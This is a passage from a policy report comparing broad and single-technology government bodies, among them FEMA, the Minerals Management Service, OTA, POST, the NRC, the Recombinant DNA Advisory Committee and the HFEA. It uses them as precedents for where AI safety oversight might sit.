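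The mixed agencies scored almost the same on their regulatory programmes (49.0) as on their other programmes (48.2). If other duties had crowded out regulation, the regulatory scores should have been lower. The agencies performed poorly on both kinds of programme, which looks more like a general management problem than the neglect of one mission in favour of another.

Carrigan also tested whether confusion about goals explained the gap. In federal staff surveys, 29% of employees at mixed agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 32% elsewhere. Accounting for this difference reduced the gap by only about a seventh. He suggests that mixed agencies may also struggle because their tasks need a lot of coordination.

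Other combinations did much less harm. Carrigan tested six, and only agencies that combined services delivered directly by federal employees with other kinds of programme did significantly worse. Agencies that combined research with other work scored about the same as the rest. This is mildly reassuring for the US institute, which combines research, testing and advice but does not regulate.

The scores have weaknesses. A Republican White House gave higher scores to agencies with a more conservative reputation, and the difference in political leaning between the Labor and Interior departments was worth about 11 points, more than the penalty for mixing missions. The scores also measured whether programmes met their stated goals, and an agency responsible for preventing a rare disaster could meet its goals every year and still be badly prepared. Carrigan compared kinds of task, so his results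 do not show whether covering AI and quantum computing together would hurt the work on either.

### The regulator behind the Gulf oil spill

The Interior Department's Minerals Management Service (MMS) is the standard example of an agency with conflicting missions. It leased offshore areas to oil companies, collected the government's revenue from them and regulated the safety of their drilling. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig caused about 4.9 million barrels of oil to spill into the Gulf of Mexico. A month later, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would divide the MMS into three because its missions conflicted. Congress had split the Atomic Energy Commission for similar reasons in 1974.

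The usual explanation is that MMS raised money from oil and so had little desire to slow production with strict safety rules. There was evidence of misconduct. Inspectors in one Louisiana office had accepted meals, hunting trips and tickets to sporting events from companies, and some MMS scientists complained that managers overruled their warnings about environmental risks.

Carrigan doubts that revenue collection caused the lax regulation. The MMS's predecessor, the US Geological Survey, was a scientific agency that had neglected revenue, at a cost of several hundred million dollars a year. When the Interior Department created the MMS in 1982, it therefore kept the revenue staff apart from the offshore staff. In 2008, 56% of the agency's accounting and budget staff worked in Colorado. Fewer than 1% worked in Louisiana, where 69% of its engineers and investigators were based. The two divisions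 had trouble even sharing production data. Revenue collection was supposedly the favoured mission, but it also attracted most of the criticism. From 1986 to 2009, GAO published 34 reports mainly about revenue and only seven mainly about offshore energy.

His budget figures, however, suggest that revenue could have harmed safety in a different way, by drawing money away from the prevention of a rare disaster. This may have happened even though the accountants and the inspectors hardly met. Congress responded to the revenue division's visible failures by giving it more money. From 1983 to 2002 its budget rose by almost 50% in real terms, while the offshore division's fell by 38% over the 15 years to 1997. Funding for the safety regulators within the offshore division fell by 24%. Until Congress let the offshore division keep some rental income in the late 1990s, its budget tended to fall when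 the revenue division's rose.

The conflict between leasing and safety is more plausible, because the same division handled both and the staff for each worked closely together. But it could have led the agency to neglect either task, and Carrigan argues that Congress, presidents and public opinion determined which one it neglected. The table counts the congressional hearings at which MMS staff testified, and some hearings covered more than one subject.

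| Period | Leasing | Safety regulation | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982–85 | 12 | 5 | 8 |
| 1986–89 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 1990–93 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| 1994–97 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| 1998–2001 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| 2002–05 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2006–09 | 9 | 0 | 10 |

After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, President George H. W. Bush banned drilling in many areas, and Congress gave the MMS new duties to prevent spills. By the mid-1990s, politicians wanted more domestic oil. A 1995 law encouraged drilling in deep water, and a 2006 law required the agency to offer over eight million acres of the Gulf for lease within a year. The agency combined the same missions throughout, so combining them cannot explain why its priorities changed.

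Carrigan concludes that a separate safety agency would have faced much the same political pressure. His argument is persuasive about the direction of the pressure but less so about its effect, because a separate agency might have complained more openly or asked for money in its own name. He acknowledges that splitting the MMS could help if it gave safety officials more insulation.

Splitting missions between agencies also has costs. Before 1982 two agencies shared the offshore work, and a congressional committee blamed the arrangement for neglect, duplication and turf wars. Carrigan therefore argues that combining conflicting missions can sometimes be better than separating them.

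The MMS's offshore division covered a single industry. Its closest counterpart is a narrow AI body that has to promote AI companies as well as check their models. Offshore oil spills were at historically low levels until the MMS's last year as regulator, so its record was also a poor indicator of the danger.

### AI as the favoured mission and as the neglected one

In late 2026 AI has more in common with terrorism in 2003, as a new fear that dominates politics, than with the hurricanes that the Department of Homeland Security neglected after it absorbed FEMA. If a government put its AI specialists into a broad technology body now, the body's leaders might move staff from gene synthesis or quantum computing to AI. They could neglect AI later, after another technology had alarmed the public.

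The FBI's example shows that a large, broad agency can move hundreds of people within months of a shock, while a 12-person AI unit has nobody to reassign. This helps most if the first shock is small, because preparing only after an AI catastrophe may be too late. The agents who moved to counter-terrorism could use many of their existing skills, but a broad technology agency would have to train a reserve of staff in AI beforehand to respond as quickly.

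GAO's count of shared capabilities suggests dividing the work by how much it overlaps with ordinary emergency work. If an AI-assisted attack cut off electricity or spread a disease, hospitals and emergency crews would need much the same equipment and plans as in other disasters. Preparing for those consequences fits well in a broad agency, because its work on storms and epidemics keeps the equipment and plans in use. According to the Congressional Research Service, FEMA already has a role in some incidents outside the main federal disaster law. Testing whether a model can evade its developer's control shares much less with ordinary emergency work, so a broad agency could stop doing it without noticing any loss in its response to hurricanes.

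## The record of broad technology bodies

The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) dealt with new technologies in general, which FEMA and the Minerals Management Service did not, though each had several missions. OTA staff advised Congress on subjects as different as nuclear war and wheelchairs until Congress stopped funding the office in 1995. Most of its publications are still available, so outsiders can check which dangers it studied and for how long.

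### An office to answer Congress's questions

In the 1960s many members of Congress felt outmatched by the president's scientific advisers. According to *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle, 1995), Representative Emilio Daddario led the campaign for a new office, where he wanted experts to watch new technologies and warn Congress about harmful side effects. Most of his colleagues mainly wanted technical advice from outside the executive branch. Critics who feared regulation called Daddario's idea "technology harassment", so its supporters increasingly stressed the need for independent advice.

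The House passed the bill creating the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) by 256 votes to 118, and President Nixon signed it in October 1972. The act, reproduced in OTA's electronic archive, *The OTA Legacy*, gave the office the basic function of providing "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. OTA could require federal agencies to supply information, but the act forbade it to run laboratories or test facilities.

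An early version of the bill let the president appoint four members of the governing board. Representative Jack Brooks objected that the president would then control the office. The final act put six senators and six representatives on the board, three from each party in each chamber. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate. The board appointed the director for six years but could dismiss the director sooner.

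At the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), only a committee chair, the board or the director could request a study, and the director had to consult the board first. Staff checked whether they had the resources and whether members of both parties were interested, and the board then decided. A full assessment took one to two years. Staff wrote it with help from a panel of outside experts and interested groups, then sent it out for review. After its first assessment, OTA stopped recommending policies and instead described the likely consequences of several options.

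Kunkle found that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) answered requests and never became the early-warning body that Daddario had wanted, even though he was its first director. Senator Edward Kennedy, the first chairman of OTA's board, proposed the first study, on generic drugs, to settle an argument in his own health subcommittee. The board approved the study without waiting for the outside advisory council that was supposed to help choose subjects. The council's chairman resigned in 1975.

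OTA's second director, Russell Peterson, tried to revive the original idea by listing priorities for future work. Peter Blair, a former assistant director of OTA, explains in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* that this failed because several committee chairs sat on the board and thought Peterson's list would use up resources they wanted for their own requests. Peterson left after about a year. His successor, John Gibbons, stayed for 14 years and surveyed the committees annually to find out what they needed.

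The people who controlled the agenda were focused on bills and hearings, and they would probably have used an AI-only adviser for the same work, so breadth was not the main obstacle to early warning here. A legislature that wanted early warnings could reserve part of the budget for studies that no committee had requested.

### How big it was

Sources put OTA's staff at between 130 and 210 because they count different people. Congress limited the office to 143 "staff employees" from 1985 to 1995. The Office of Technology Assessment gives a total of about 200, which includes a permanent core of 143 and temporary specialists hired for particular studies. AIP's *On the Edge* (1995) reports 190 employees in March 1995. Leary (1995), in *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*, mentions 130 professionals, which excludes support staff. The highest number, 210 in 1993, comes from federal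 budget documents. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* suggests that these documents may have started including contractors in 1992.

By 1995 OTA had six research programmes. One, International Security and Space, covered arms control, weapons proliferation and terrorism, along with defence and civilian space policy. The other five covered energy and transport, industry and telecommunications, education, the environment, and health. If OTA had divided its 130 professionals equally among the programmes, each would have had about 22.

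### How often it studied catastrophes

The Congressional Research Service estimates that OTA produced about 750 publications, including full assessments, background papers, case studies and workshop proceedings. The archive lists roughly 720 titles, 17 of them annual reports. Sorting the other 700 or so by title gives a rough measure of how often OTA worked on catastrophic hazards.

| Subject of title | Titles | Share of total | First and last year |
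|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war, weapons of mass destruction, missile defence and arms control | 25 | 3.6% | 1977–95 |
| HIV and AIDS | 14 | 2.0% | 1985–95 |
| Other infectious diseases and vaccines | About 7 | 1.0% | 1979–95 |
| Climate change | 5 | 0.7% | 1991–94 |
| All of these | About 51 | 7.3% | 1977–95 |

The share of titles about future catastrophes is smaller than 7.3%. AIDS was already killing many people when OTA began writing about it, and the other disease titles concern familiar problems such as tuberculosis and influenza vaccination. No title refers to preparing for a new pandemic. None mentions artificial intelligence, although in 1982 OTA published the summary of a workshop on the social effects of robots.

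The number of titles is only a rough measure of how much work OTA did on a subject. A single 1976 study of public transport planning accounts for 11 titles because OTA published it in separate volumes, and three of the 25 weapons titles belong to one study of nuclear proliferation. A report with a general title, such as *Technology Transfer to the Middle East*, could also include a chapter on weapons. Still, the count shows that catastrophic hazards were a small but regular part of OTA's work.

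The choice of index matters too. The Office of Technology Assessment's *OTA Publications*, a list by subject that Princeton University keeps online, has 48 titles under defence technology, of which 22 concern weapons of mass destruction, nuclear war, missile defence or arms control. OTA's defence specialists may therefore have spent almost half their effort on such dangers, but the titles under this heading don't show how much attention the office as a whole gave them. OTA gave nuclear war no heading of its own and referred readers to defence technology and hazardous waste.

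### Whether it kept going

The dates of the reports reveal more about sustained attention than the totals do.

| Subject | Titles by year |
|---|---|
| Weapons proliferation and safeguards | 1977 (3), 1993 (2), 1994 (2), 1995 (2) |
| Missile defence and weapons in space | 1984 (2), 1985 (2), 1988 (1) |
| Checking compliance with arms treaties | 1988 (1), 1990 (1), 1991 (2), 1992 (1) |
| HIV and AIDS | 1985 (1), 1987 (2), 1988 (3), 1990 (2), 1991 (1), 1992 (2), 1994 (1), 1995 (2) |

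OTA published its study of nuclear proliferation in 1977 and then, judging by titles, nothing more on the subject until 1993. During that time South Africa built nuclear weapons and Pakistan gained the ability to build them. When OTA returned to the subject, the Soviet Union had collapsed and Congress was worried about what would happen to Soviet weapons. The missile defence reports followed President Reagan's 1983 announcement of the Strategic Defense Initiative, and the reports on treaties came out while the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating limits on long-range nuclear weapons.

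AIDS received the steadiest attention of the four because it was a visible disease with patients, campaigners and a growing federal budget, which gave committees new questions almost every year. Jones and Baumgartner's theory of attention would predict this pattern. OTA's specialists could write a good report on a rare danger, but only if a committee asked for one.

Breadth did have an advantage in 1993. OTA already employed people who understood weapons, export controls and the Soviet Union, and they produced six titles on proliferation in just over two years. A new office set up after the Soviet collapse would have had to hire such people first. But the advantage came from keeping a security team between crises, which a body limited to weapons could also have done.

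Technical findings that threaten a president's project can draw political attacks, as OTA's missile defence work did. In 1984 Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defence secretary, wrote an OTA background paper that doubted the system would work as planned. The administration said the paper had exposed defence secrets, but that charge did not hold up. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff of political bias.

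Kunkle writes that OTA largely avoided controversy afterwards, but it published critical assessments of missile defence in 1985 and 1988, so any retreat was not immediate. Kunkle also writes that powerful people attacked OTA when it took on contentious subjects, but when it avoided such subjects, few people noticed it and its work looked much like that of the Congressional Research Service. An AI adviser could face the same problem. Warnings about a model that the government wants to promote would make enemies, while uncontroversial summaries would make the adviser look unnecessary.

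### Why Congress stopped paying

Republicans won control of the House and Senate in the 1994 elections and promised to shrink the government, starting with Congress itself. AIP reports that their leaders wanted to cut $200 million from a legislative budget of $2.4 billion. OTA cost about $22 million, so closing it would provide 11% of the savings. Representative Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible, praised OTA's staff but argued that other agencies could do the same work. Others complained that OTA's reports arrived after Congress had made its decisions.

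OTA closed on 29 September 1995. Its staff hurried to finish 60 to 65 reports that year, up from the usual 50 or so, but some of the larger studies were too far from completion. According to Leary, one of these was on protecting against weapons of mass destruction held by terrorists or small countries. The closure therefore ended OTA's work on a catastrophic risk that it had just begun to study regularly.

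Gibbons, by then President Clinton's science adviser, blamed OTA's neutrality for its lack of defenders: "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one." Blair told Statecraft that OTA lacked defenders because it worked for committee leaders and had little contact with ordinary members. When the election brought in new members and chairs, many of them did not know what OTA did. Blair doubts that the missile defence dispute was a major cause.

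OTA's breadth probably contributed to its closure by making it easier to accuse of duplicating other agencies' work. An office that writes about farming, medicine, space and schools will overlap with some other agency on almost every subject, and Packard complained that OTA had moved into areas beyond science. Breadth may also have left OTA without committed supporters, since no industry or campaign depended on its work as a whole. But a narrow office that worked mainly for committee leaders would also have had few supporters among ordinary members.

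OTA's small size and separateness made it a convenient target. GAO lost far more people, with its staff falling by 39% between 1992 and 1998, but it survived. Blair points out that closing OTA saved about 1% of the legislative budget and let Republicans claim that they had abolished an entire agency. A politician who wanted to make a similar claim would get more credit for closing an independent AI institute than for cutting an AI team inside a large department.

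### A law without money

Congress never repealed the 1972 act. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress stopped providing money beyond what OTA needed to close. The act still authorises a director, a board and an advisory council, so Congress could reopen the office through an ordinary spending bill. The House voted $6 million for this in 2019, but the final bill included no money for it.

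OTA's statutory basis therefore preserved its legal existence but none of its work. One case can't overturn Lewis's finding that agencies created by statute tend to last longer on average, but this one shows a limit to the protection a statute gives. OTA also had a fixed-term director and an even party balance. Lewis links both features to longer agency lives and attributes their effect to the distance they put between an agency and the president. They did not protect OTA from the legislators who approved its budget each year.

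The bill to write the US AI institute into law would leave it exposed in the same way, since Congress could still refuse to fund it.

### The replacement inside GAO

Packard had said that other agencies could take over any of OTA's functions that Congress still needed. Representative Amo Houghton, a Republican on OTA's board, tried to ensure this by moving most of OTA's money and analysts to the Congressional Research Service. The Senate Appropriations Committee opposed a merger, arguing that the two organisations worked too differently, and Houghton's plan did not become law. Congress increased its requests for studies from the National Academies, a group of private scientific bodies, but the number soon returned to its earlier level.

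GAO set up a small centre for technology and engineering in 2000. The next year, Congress told it to spend up to $500,000 on a trial technology assessment. After consulting congressional staff and receiving requests from senators, GAO chose biometrics for border security as the topic. It published the assessment in November 2002, seven years after OTA closed. From 2002 to 2019 GAO produced 16 technology assessments, slightly fewer than one a year. Most of the old capacity had clearly gone, although the figure is not directly comparable with OTA's 50 publications a year, which included many shorter papers.

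In 2019 GAO created a larger office called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics, and planned to increase its analysts from 49 to 140. Congress had still not passed a law specifically assigning technology assessment to GAO. It instead gave instructions in the reports that accompany spending bills, a much weaker legal basis than OTA's. The work still continued up to 2020, the end of the period the Congressional Research Service covers, probably because GAO was a large agency with a secure role in auditing the government.

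A drawback of this arrangement is that GAO's leaders can use technology specialists to audit ordinary federal programmes, and outsiders may not notice if assessments become less frequent. Blair also says that GAO has not fully reproduced OTA's peer review, expert staff and outside advisers. In 2018, Congress asked the National Academy of Public Administration for advice. The Academy favoured strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service and adding a science adviser for Congress. It did not consider reviving OTA, because Congress had been building up GAO since 2002.

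GAO's 2018 assessment of AI concentrated on cybersecurity, automated vehicles, criminal justice and financial services, and a 2025 assessment covered the environmental and human effects of generative AI. These are reasonable subjects for an agency that audits the whole government, but they are very different from the tests for biological weapons risks and the loss-of-control studies that an AI safety institute might do.

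### Parliamentary offices in Europe

According to OTA's archive, the office was widely imitated abroad. Like OTA and GAO's team, its European counterparts advise politicians and have no power over companies. Their histories therefore help us judge whether a broad adviser can survive and which subjects it picks. They are little help in predicting whether a broad regulator would resist industry pressure, or whether a broad testing body could keep its access to frontier models.

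Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) has lasted longer than OTA. Bennett (2026), in *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology*, says it has connected Parliament with research for over 35 years. According to its *Editorial policy*, POST mostly supports select committees, which examine the work of government, but it also scans for emerging issues. This scanning gives it some of the early-warning role that Peterson could not establish at OTA.

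POST has followed AI for several years. In October 2024 it published short papers on how Britain should regulate AI and on AI in the workforce. *Artificial intelligence (AI) and employment* (2025) also covered AI's effects on work. The summary of its *Policy implications of artificial intelligence (AI)* lists privacy, intellectual property and disinformation among AI's risks. In June 2026 POST published a paper on using AI to withstand cyberattacks, along with others on vapes, small solar panels and help for families with young children.

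The cyber paper comes closest to catastrophic risk. The others cover subjects that members of Parliament hear about from voters and companies, and they may serve Parliament well. As OTA did, POST writes regularly about AI but only occasionally about its worst dangers. POST has lasted a long time without specialising in those dangers, and when the British government wanted specialists, it had to create the UK institute.

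Germany's equivalent, TAB, has advised the federal parliament since 1990. A research institute in Karlsruhe runs it under contract, so its analysts belong to a larger scientific organisation and are not parliamentary staff. TAB has studied autonomous weapons and, in 2023, ChatGPT and similar language models. In a 2011 report, it also examined a hypothetical catastrophe, a long and widespread power cut, and concluded that within days the authorities would no longer be able to guarantee essential supplies to the population.

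OTA had studied a similar danger in a 1990 report on how natural disasters and sabotage could damage the electricity system. Both cases count against the claim that a broad adviser will ignore rare disasters altogether. However, a large power cut is easier to study than loss of control over AI, because smaller ones happen regularly and engineers know how the system fails.

The Danish Board of Technology began in the 1980s and became known for panels in which ordinary citizens questioned experts and wrote their own conclusions. The government withdrew its funding in 2011, and the Board ceased to be a public body but continued from 2012 as an independent foundation. It then had to find money for individual projects, which gives clients more influence over what it studies than a parliament has when it provides a general grant. A foundation can study catastrophic AI risk for as long as somebody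 will pay for the work, but it has no official right to a minister's attention.

### British bodies for faster regulation

Two newer British bodies also cover many technologies but have a different purpose. A 2019 government white paper proposed the Regulatory Horizons Council to advise ministers on how rules should change to help new technologies reach the market safely. Its subjects included fusion energy, genetic technologies, brain implants and the use of AI in medical devices. In October 2024 the government launched the Regulatory Innovation Office, inside the science and technology ministry, and gave it the Council's functions.

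The new office set out to reduce delays for companies with new products. Its first priorities were engineering biology, space, AI in healthcare, and drones and other autonomous vehicles. AI was therefore a priority from the start, but as a technology that slow regulators might be holding back. Among these fields, a safety failure could be most serious in engineering biology, where an office meant to reduce delays could help by making responsible rules clearer or do harm by rushing them.

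The Council lasted only a few years as a separate body, but much of its work continued after it merged into the Regulatory Innovation Office. If closures were counted as failures, the merger would count against broad bodies, and Ofcom's replacement of the Independent Television Commission would count against narrow ones. The merger may have changed very little for catastrophic AI risk. The UK institute sits in the same ministry, so ministers could leave the most dangerous models to its staff while the Office worked on getting products approved.

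## The record of single-technology regulators

The broad advisory offices studied catastrophes mainly when politicians asked them to. A body created to watch one hazardous technology might do better, and three such bodies have histories long enough to check. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) reviewed genetic engineering in American laboratories. Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) licenses fertility clinics and embryo research. Their records help to show whether a narrow mandate helps a body survive, keep to its mission, retain its expertise and stay focused on the worst outcomes.

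### Why Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), was set up in 1946 to manage the government's nuclear programmes, mainly weapons. A 1954 act gave it two more jobs: promoting private nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation*, calls the three roles "inseparable and incompatible" in many respects. Walker was the NRC's historian, so he had some reason to favour the arrangement that replaced the AEC, but his examples are specific.

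In 1956 a group of utilities applied to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to build a fast breeder reactor, a new and complex type, within 30 miles of Detroit. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, concluded that it had too little information to be sure the reactor would be safe there. Before the review was finished, the AEC's chairman had promised to attend the groundbreaking ceremony, according to Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues (2026) in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*. The AEC granted the permit. A cooling problem later melted two of the reactor's 103 fuel assemblies, but the reactor released no radiation.

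The AEC's research budget is stronger evidence of neglect. By the late 1960s reactors had grown so large that experts feared a core without cooling water could melt through the building meant to contain it. Safety depended on emergency cooling systems that nobody had tested at full scale. The AEC had planned a reactor to test them, but Walker reports that it diverted money from that project and other safety research to develop breeder reactors, despite complaints from its safety staff and the advisory committee.

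In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers ran small experiments with a simulated core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. About 90% of the emergency coolant escaped through the original leak without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the results did not prove that the real systems would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from its congressional oversight committee.

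The AEC dealt with a single technology, yet it diverted money from research on that technology's worst possible accident to a more popular project. The multitask model predicts this when one task has a visible product and the other prevents something rare.

Opponents of nuclear power had long argued that the Atomic Energy Commission could not be trusted to regulate an industry it also promoted. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973–74, President Nixon also wanted a new agency, because he thought it could license plants faster. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed on separating promotion from regulation. Congress passed the Energy Reorganization Act in 1974, and the NRC opened the following January. Research and promotion went to another agency, which soon became part of the Energy Department.

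### What the single mission changed

The split gave safety officials the final decision on reactors and ended their direct competition with breeder research. Habits changed more slowly because the NRC inherited the AEC's regulatory work and much of its outlook. In March 1979 a stuck valve and a series of operator errors melted about half of a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The containment building held, and very little radiation escaped. A presidential commission criticised the NRC for putting licensing ahead of safety and found some of the AEC's promotional attitude "in key offices below the top".

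A visible accident, rather than the new statute, led the NRC to shift its effort from licensing new reactors to checking those already running. It stationed two inspectors at every plant, tightened training rules for operators and began to analyse operating data systematically. Longstreth and colleagues report that it issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978.

The NRC also had a method for studying accidents that had not happened yet. Probabilistic risk assessment breaks an accident into a chain of failures and estimates the chance of each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large pipe breaks once in 10,000 years of reactor operation and that emergency cooling fails one time in 100:

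1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1 core melt in 1,000,000 reactor-years

For 100 reactors running for 40 years, that is a risk of about 0.4%. But the multiplication is valid only if the two failures are unrelated. If an event such as an earthquake broke the pipe and disabled the cooling together once in 100,000 reactor-years, the total risk would be 11 times as high. The NRC learned about shared causes within weeks of opening, when a technician looking for air leaks with a lighted candle set fire to electrical cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The fire nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment.

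The summary of a large 1975 study using this method reported that reactors were much less dangerous than fires, dam failures or hurricanes, but critics said the data did not support such comparisons. The NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary in January 1979, two months before Three Mile Island. The method remained in use, and since 2000 the NRC has graded problems at plants by how much they matter to safety. This partly solves the measurement problem, because politicians can see whether inspectors find and correct the faults most likely to lead to a disaster.

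Events still shifted the NRC's attention. It demanded protection against aircraft after the September 2001 attacks, and the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan took up much of its time. But its attention moved from one possible cause of a reactor disaster to another, which was a much smaller change than FEMA's shift from hurricanes to terrorism.

### Complaints that it was too cautious

Reactor operators argued that the NRC overwhelmed them with minor rules. In 1994 several utilities commissioned a study by the consulting firm Towers Perrin, in which 41% of the plant employees surveyed reported retribution by the NRC for refusing its requests. The utilities had an interest in the result, but the NRC's inspector general also found that inspectors did not clearly understand how to focus on the most serious safety problems. In 1997 GAO made the opposite complaint, that the NRC tolerated declining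 performance at some plants.

In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut the budget of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) by a third unless it based its rules more on measured risk. The NRC suspended its old inspection programme, worked with industry on a new one and tested it at eight reactors. Both the industry and a prominent safety critic praised the result. The NRC had already survived attempts to dismantle it in the early 1980s, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025).

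Licensing delays are harder to blame on the single mission. One reactor at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania received its operating licence in 1976, six years after its construction permit, while its sister unit took 13 years, from 1974 to 1987. But the average time to get a construction permit had already risen from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970, when the AEC was still promoting the industry. Utilities also faced slower growth in demand, higher labour costs and, after a 1971 court ruling, environmental reviews for every licence.

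Existing American reactors improved under strict oversight, from just over 60% of their potential output in the 1980s to more than 90% by 2000. The more serious objection concerns the plants that companies never built. If caution about reactors leads utilities to burn coal instead, more people die from air pollution, but those deaths do not count against a nuclear safety regulator. Longstreth and colleagues, whose organisation promotes energy innovation, therefore think Congress was right to make the NRC consider the benefits of nuclear power. A regulator that deals only with AI disasters could likewise ignore medical or economic benefits that its rules delayed.

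### The changes since 2024

The ADVANCE Act, which passed in 2024 with large majorities from both parties, required the NRC to update its mission so that it would not unnecessarily limit the safe use of nuclear energy. In January 2025, the NRC adopted a new mission statement. It still commits to protecting public health and safety, but now "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of civilian nuclear technology. The NRC covers the same technology under the same name, but it has regained some of the concern for the industry's growth that Congress removed in 1974.

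President Trump went much further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, in which he accused the NRC of "trying to insulate Americans from the most remote risks". A catastrophe regulator exists to watch for such risks. He told the agency to rewrite its rules within 18 months, set deadlines for licences and cut staff outside reactor licensing. He had already put the NRC's rules under White House review through another order. He also dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson. Statistical studies link fixed terms and freedom from White House review to agencies lasting longer, but these events show that a president can weaken such protections without closing the agency.

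The NRC lost experts as its work increased. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that 510 employees had left in 16 months, many of them senior specialists, while only 59 had joined (Bloomberg Government, *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work*, 2026). GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September, called on the NRC to assess its workforce needs better. In June, GAO (2026) had reported that the NRC had carried out none of the nine recommendations GAO had marked as priorities a year earlier, which covered areas including the security of radioactive materials.

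Licensing has become faster. The NRC finished its technical review of TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming in 18 months, nine months early and 11% under budget. The NRC can easily report such figures to Congress, but a missed safety problem may not appear for decades. A September letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned whether the NRC had studied the combined effect of its changes, which cover 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents.

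One change affects the advisory committee that warned about the Detroit reactor. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee will concentrate on new designs and the most important safety issues. Longstreth and colleagues support this because routine reviews took up the experts' time. But familiar technology can become more dangerous as it grows. In the 1960s the committee warned about core melting in reactors of an ordinary type that had become much bigger. The new rule also lets it examine "emerging safety issues", so it could still give such a warning if the NRC interprets that phrase broadly.

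The NRC has also reconnected its work with that of the government's reactor developers. Its 2026 rule, *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy*, lets companies use earlier approvals from the Energy Department or the Department of War (the renamed Defense Department) to support a commercial licence application. This avoids repeating sound analysis. But the Energy Department is trying to get new reactors built quickly, so the NRC's independence now depends partly on how critically its staff examine the department's work.

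### A committee for genetic engineering

In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that an altered microbe might escape and spread disease or cancer. That October, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American academic research in medicine, set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC). After scientists met at Asilomar in California the next February, the committee helped write safety guidelines, which NIH issued in 1976. The guidelines required stricter laboratory containment for more dangerous experiments.

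The RAC was an advisory committee with no power over private companies, but universities that broke the guidelines risked losing NIH grants. Its members were outside experts who served part-time, so it could draw on leading scientists without paying full-time salaries. In 1978 the government enlarged it and added more members from outside science, including people who knew about law, ethics and public health.

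The number of experiments grew, and no epidemic followed. NIH relaxed the guidelines repeatedly from 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only local approval or none at all. In 1986 the government divided regulation of biotechnology products among the existing food and drug, agriculture and environment agencies, which left the RAC with much less to do.

The RAC found new work in gene therapy, which alters a patient's cells to treat disease. The first approved trial began in 1990, after the committee had debated it in public. Over the next decade the committee spent much of its time on patients' consent, side effects and trial design. These were serious questions, but they had little to do with an escaped microbe, the danger that it was created to address. This is a clear case of mission drift in a narrow body that never took on a second technology, although the original danger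 had also come to look much smaller.

NIH's director proposed abolishing the committee in 1996, partly because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed the same trials. After protests, NIH kept the committee but ended its power to approve trials. In 1999 an 18-year-old volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a gene therapy trial in Philadelphia. NIH rules required researchers to report serious adverse events promptly, but investigators then found that researchers using similar viruses had done so for only 39 of 691 events. The committee's public meetings seemed useful again, and it survived for two more decades. In 2019 NIH ended its review of individual gene therapy trials and turned the committee into one on emerging biotechnologies.

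"Died of success" is therefore a fair description of the RAC's work on gene therapy, which the FDA could handle as an ordinary branch of medicine. It fits biosafety as a whole less well. The NIH guidelines and local safety committees remained, but biologists had meanwhile learned to make dangerous viruses spread more easily. In 2011 two NIH-funded teams reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. Neither team had needed the RAC's approval. A different advisory board, founded in 2004 to consider the misuse of biology, reviewed the papers only after the teams had done the experiments.

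In response, the government paused funding for some of this research in 2014 and introduced a new review process in 2017. Attention to biosafety therefore outlasted the RAC, but it passed between several bodies and tended to return after a scare. A permanent regulator with a duty to look for new biological dangers might have acted sooner, though the RAC's history gives some reason to doubt this, since for years it had concentrated on the proposals submitted to it.

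### Britain's embryology authority

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in England in 1978. In 1984, a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that Parliament create a licensing body and forbid research on human embryos more than 14 days after fertilisation. Parliament did both in 1990, and the new body, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), began licensing the following year. Clinics need a licence from the HFEA to provide IVF, and laboratories need one to experiment on human embryos.

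Governments twice tried to move the HFEA's work into broader bodies. Labour wanted to merge the HFEA with the regulator of human tissue but dropped the plan in 2007, after a joint parliamentary committee objected. In July 2010 the new coalition government announced that it would divide the HFEA's functions among other bodies. Most would go to the Care Quality Commission, which inspected hospitals, care homes and much else. The plan was part of the government's drive to reduce the number of public bodies, a drive that also threatened the Food Standards Agency.

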